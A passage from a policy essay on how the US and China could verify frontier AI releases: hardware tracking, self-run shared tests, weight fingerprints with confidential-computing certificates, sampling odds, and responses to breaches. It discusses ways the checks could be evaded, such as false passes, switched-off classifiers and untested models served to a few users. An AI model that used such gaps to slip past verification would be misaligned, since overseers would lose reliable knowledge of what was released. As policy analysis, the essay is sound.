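Most technical proposals try to show that nobody is training a forbidden model, which is harder than checking a release. They usually rely on tracking AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would use such tracking to police a US- and China-led halt to dangerous AI development. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the available mechanisms for technical feasibility but leaves aside legal and sovereignty problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a computing cluster. Inspectors would still need other methods to work out from this record whether the cluster had followed the rules.

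Baker and colleagues give the broadest account. An inspector, they write, has to establish that the computing a company declares is accurate and follows the rules, and that the company has no large undeclared computing. They describe six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use
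- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. But they would be difficult to use between rivals, since an American engineer who reported a violation to Beijing could face prosecution at home. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

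The scheme covers work that uses thousands of chips for months. A company could serve a finished model to a few dozen partners using far fewer chips, so most of these checks might miss a restricted release.

Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support the development of such tools. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that nobody could yet confirm with confidence that China had stopped AI development. That is a serious objection to a pause, but it matters less for a release rule, which doesn't require proof that no secret model exists. The developer has to show only that it tested the model it is releasing and that the model passed.

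Rivals may also be able to build verification tools together. Bucknall and colleagues judge shared written procedures and joint research on verification to be less risky than joint testing of models. Because a partner could hide a backdoor in a shared tool to fake compliance later, they suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations.

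*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses verification methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that these differ in maturity.

### A shared test that each side runs itself

In this method, the two governments agree on a test and each runs it on its own country's models. It could work as follows:

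1. Officials pick one field, such as cyberattacks, and write down the kinds of task, the software tools the model gets, the number of attempts, and the score that should delay a release.
2. An American and a Chinese laboratory practise on the same open-weight model until their scores agree.
3. Each laboratory writes fresh tasks of the agreed kinds and keeps them secret, so that developers can't train for them.
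4. Before a release, the home laboratory tests the model and tells the other side whether it passed, along with any departures from the procedure.
5. After the release, the other side repeats the test as far as it can, which means fully for open weights and only with safeguards on for served models.

The second step requires many attempts. If a model succeeds about 60 per cent of the time and each laboratory makes 200 independent attempts, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 10 percentage points between their scores. To narrow this to 3 points, each laboratory would need about 2,000 attempts.

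Computing would not cost much by government standards, as Anthropic's cheap search of OpenBSD suggests. Skilled staff are scarcer, particularly at CAISI. The method is fairly mature. The United States and China already test models, and the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024.

The main weakness is that a laboratory may not look very hard for a reason to delay its own country's model. If the model's weights are open, the other side would probably catch a false pass soon after publication, which should deter cheating, but it might never detect one for a closed model.

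### A record that links the tested model to the released one

A company could pass the test with one model and then release another. Cryptography offers a way to detect this:

1. The developer runs the model's weights through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from it. The developer gives the fingerprint to the other government.
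2. The developer and the tester put the weights and the questions, both encrypted, into a computer with "confidential computing", a chip feature meant to keep data secret while a program uses it. Both sides have approved the program beforehand.
3. The computer runs the test and signs a certificate with the fingerprint, the name of the program and the result, which can be as short as "pass" or "fail".
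4. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, calculate the fingerprint and compare. If the developer serves the model, its chips attach a signed certificate to each answer, confirming which model produced it.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the answers a company gives its users. If a fraction f of answers come from a model other than the one tested, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of k is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If 1 per cent of answers come from another model, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only 1 answer in 10,000 does, the chance falls to 3 per cent, so a company could still serve an untested model to a handful of users.

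The fingerprint also has to cover the safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, are separate from the model, and a company could switch them off without changing the model's weights. Each update would change the fingerprint, so the governments would need a rule on which updates require a new test.

For open weights, comparing fingerprints already works and costs almost nothing. Sealed testing is less mature. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that confidential computing did not yet work across several AI chips at once, although Nvidia had indicated that it would. This limitation would affect testing of Kimi K3, which needs at least eight chips.

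Certificates for served models are the furthest from being ready and could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that it would cost $120 billion to replace 4 million Nvidia H100 chips if their security proved inadequate. A scheme limited to test computers would cost only a tiny fraction of that.

Weak hardware security is the biggest problem. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in products of this type made by Intel and its competitor AMD, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Each government would also have to trust chips from the other's suppliers, or at least chips in the other's buildings. One arrangement that could address this is a small test centre guarded by both sides, where the tester controls the machines and the developer's country controls what leaves the room.

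The shared test is the better starting point because the two governments could use existing laboratories. They could add fingerprints for open weights immediately and postpone certificates for served models until the hardware improves.

### What can follow a breach

A company can withdraw a model it runs as a service within hours, but it can't recall weights it has published. Platforms that host those weights can only make new copies harder to find.

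If one government breaks the agreement, the other has few good ways to respond. Baker and colleagues list responding in kind, imposing sanctions and export controls, and, at the extreme, launching cyber or military attacks. Responding in kind makes little sense for dangerous models. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model that helped criminals break into banks, Washington would gain nothing by letting American companies do the same. It could stop sending Beijing release notices and reports of software flaws, but Beijing would probably stop sending its own.

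Trade offers more leverage. The September summit produced a reciprocal tariff-reduction arrangement worth $30 billion, according to Mint, and either side could suspend it or let the truce lapse in January. Either penalty would be too severe for a minor breach, such as ending a hold period five days early, so the threat would deter only serious ones. For doubtful cases, Baker and colleagues suggest smaller steps, such as asking for an explanation, investigating the model involved or temporarily demanding closer checks.

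A company can break an agreement without its government's approval, so the government may not be to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues propose judging governments partly by whether they report violations on their own territory. If China reported a forbidden release to the United States before US officials noticed it, that would suggest the company had acted alone. Each government would also need the power to punish its own companies, which the voluntary American framework doesn't clearly provide.

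For open weights, an agreement would be most useful if it required the developer to send the test result and fingerprint with the advance notice, while the other government still had time to object.
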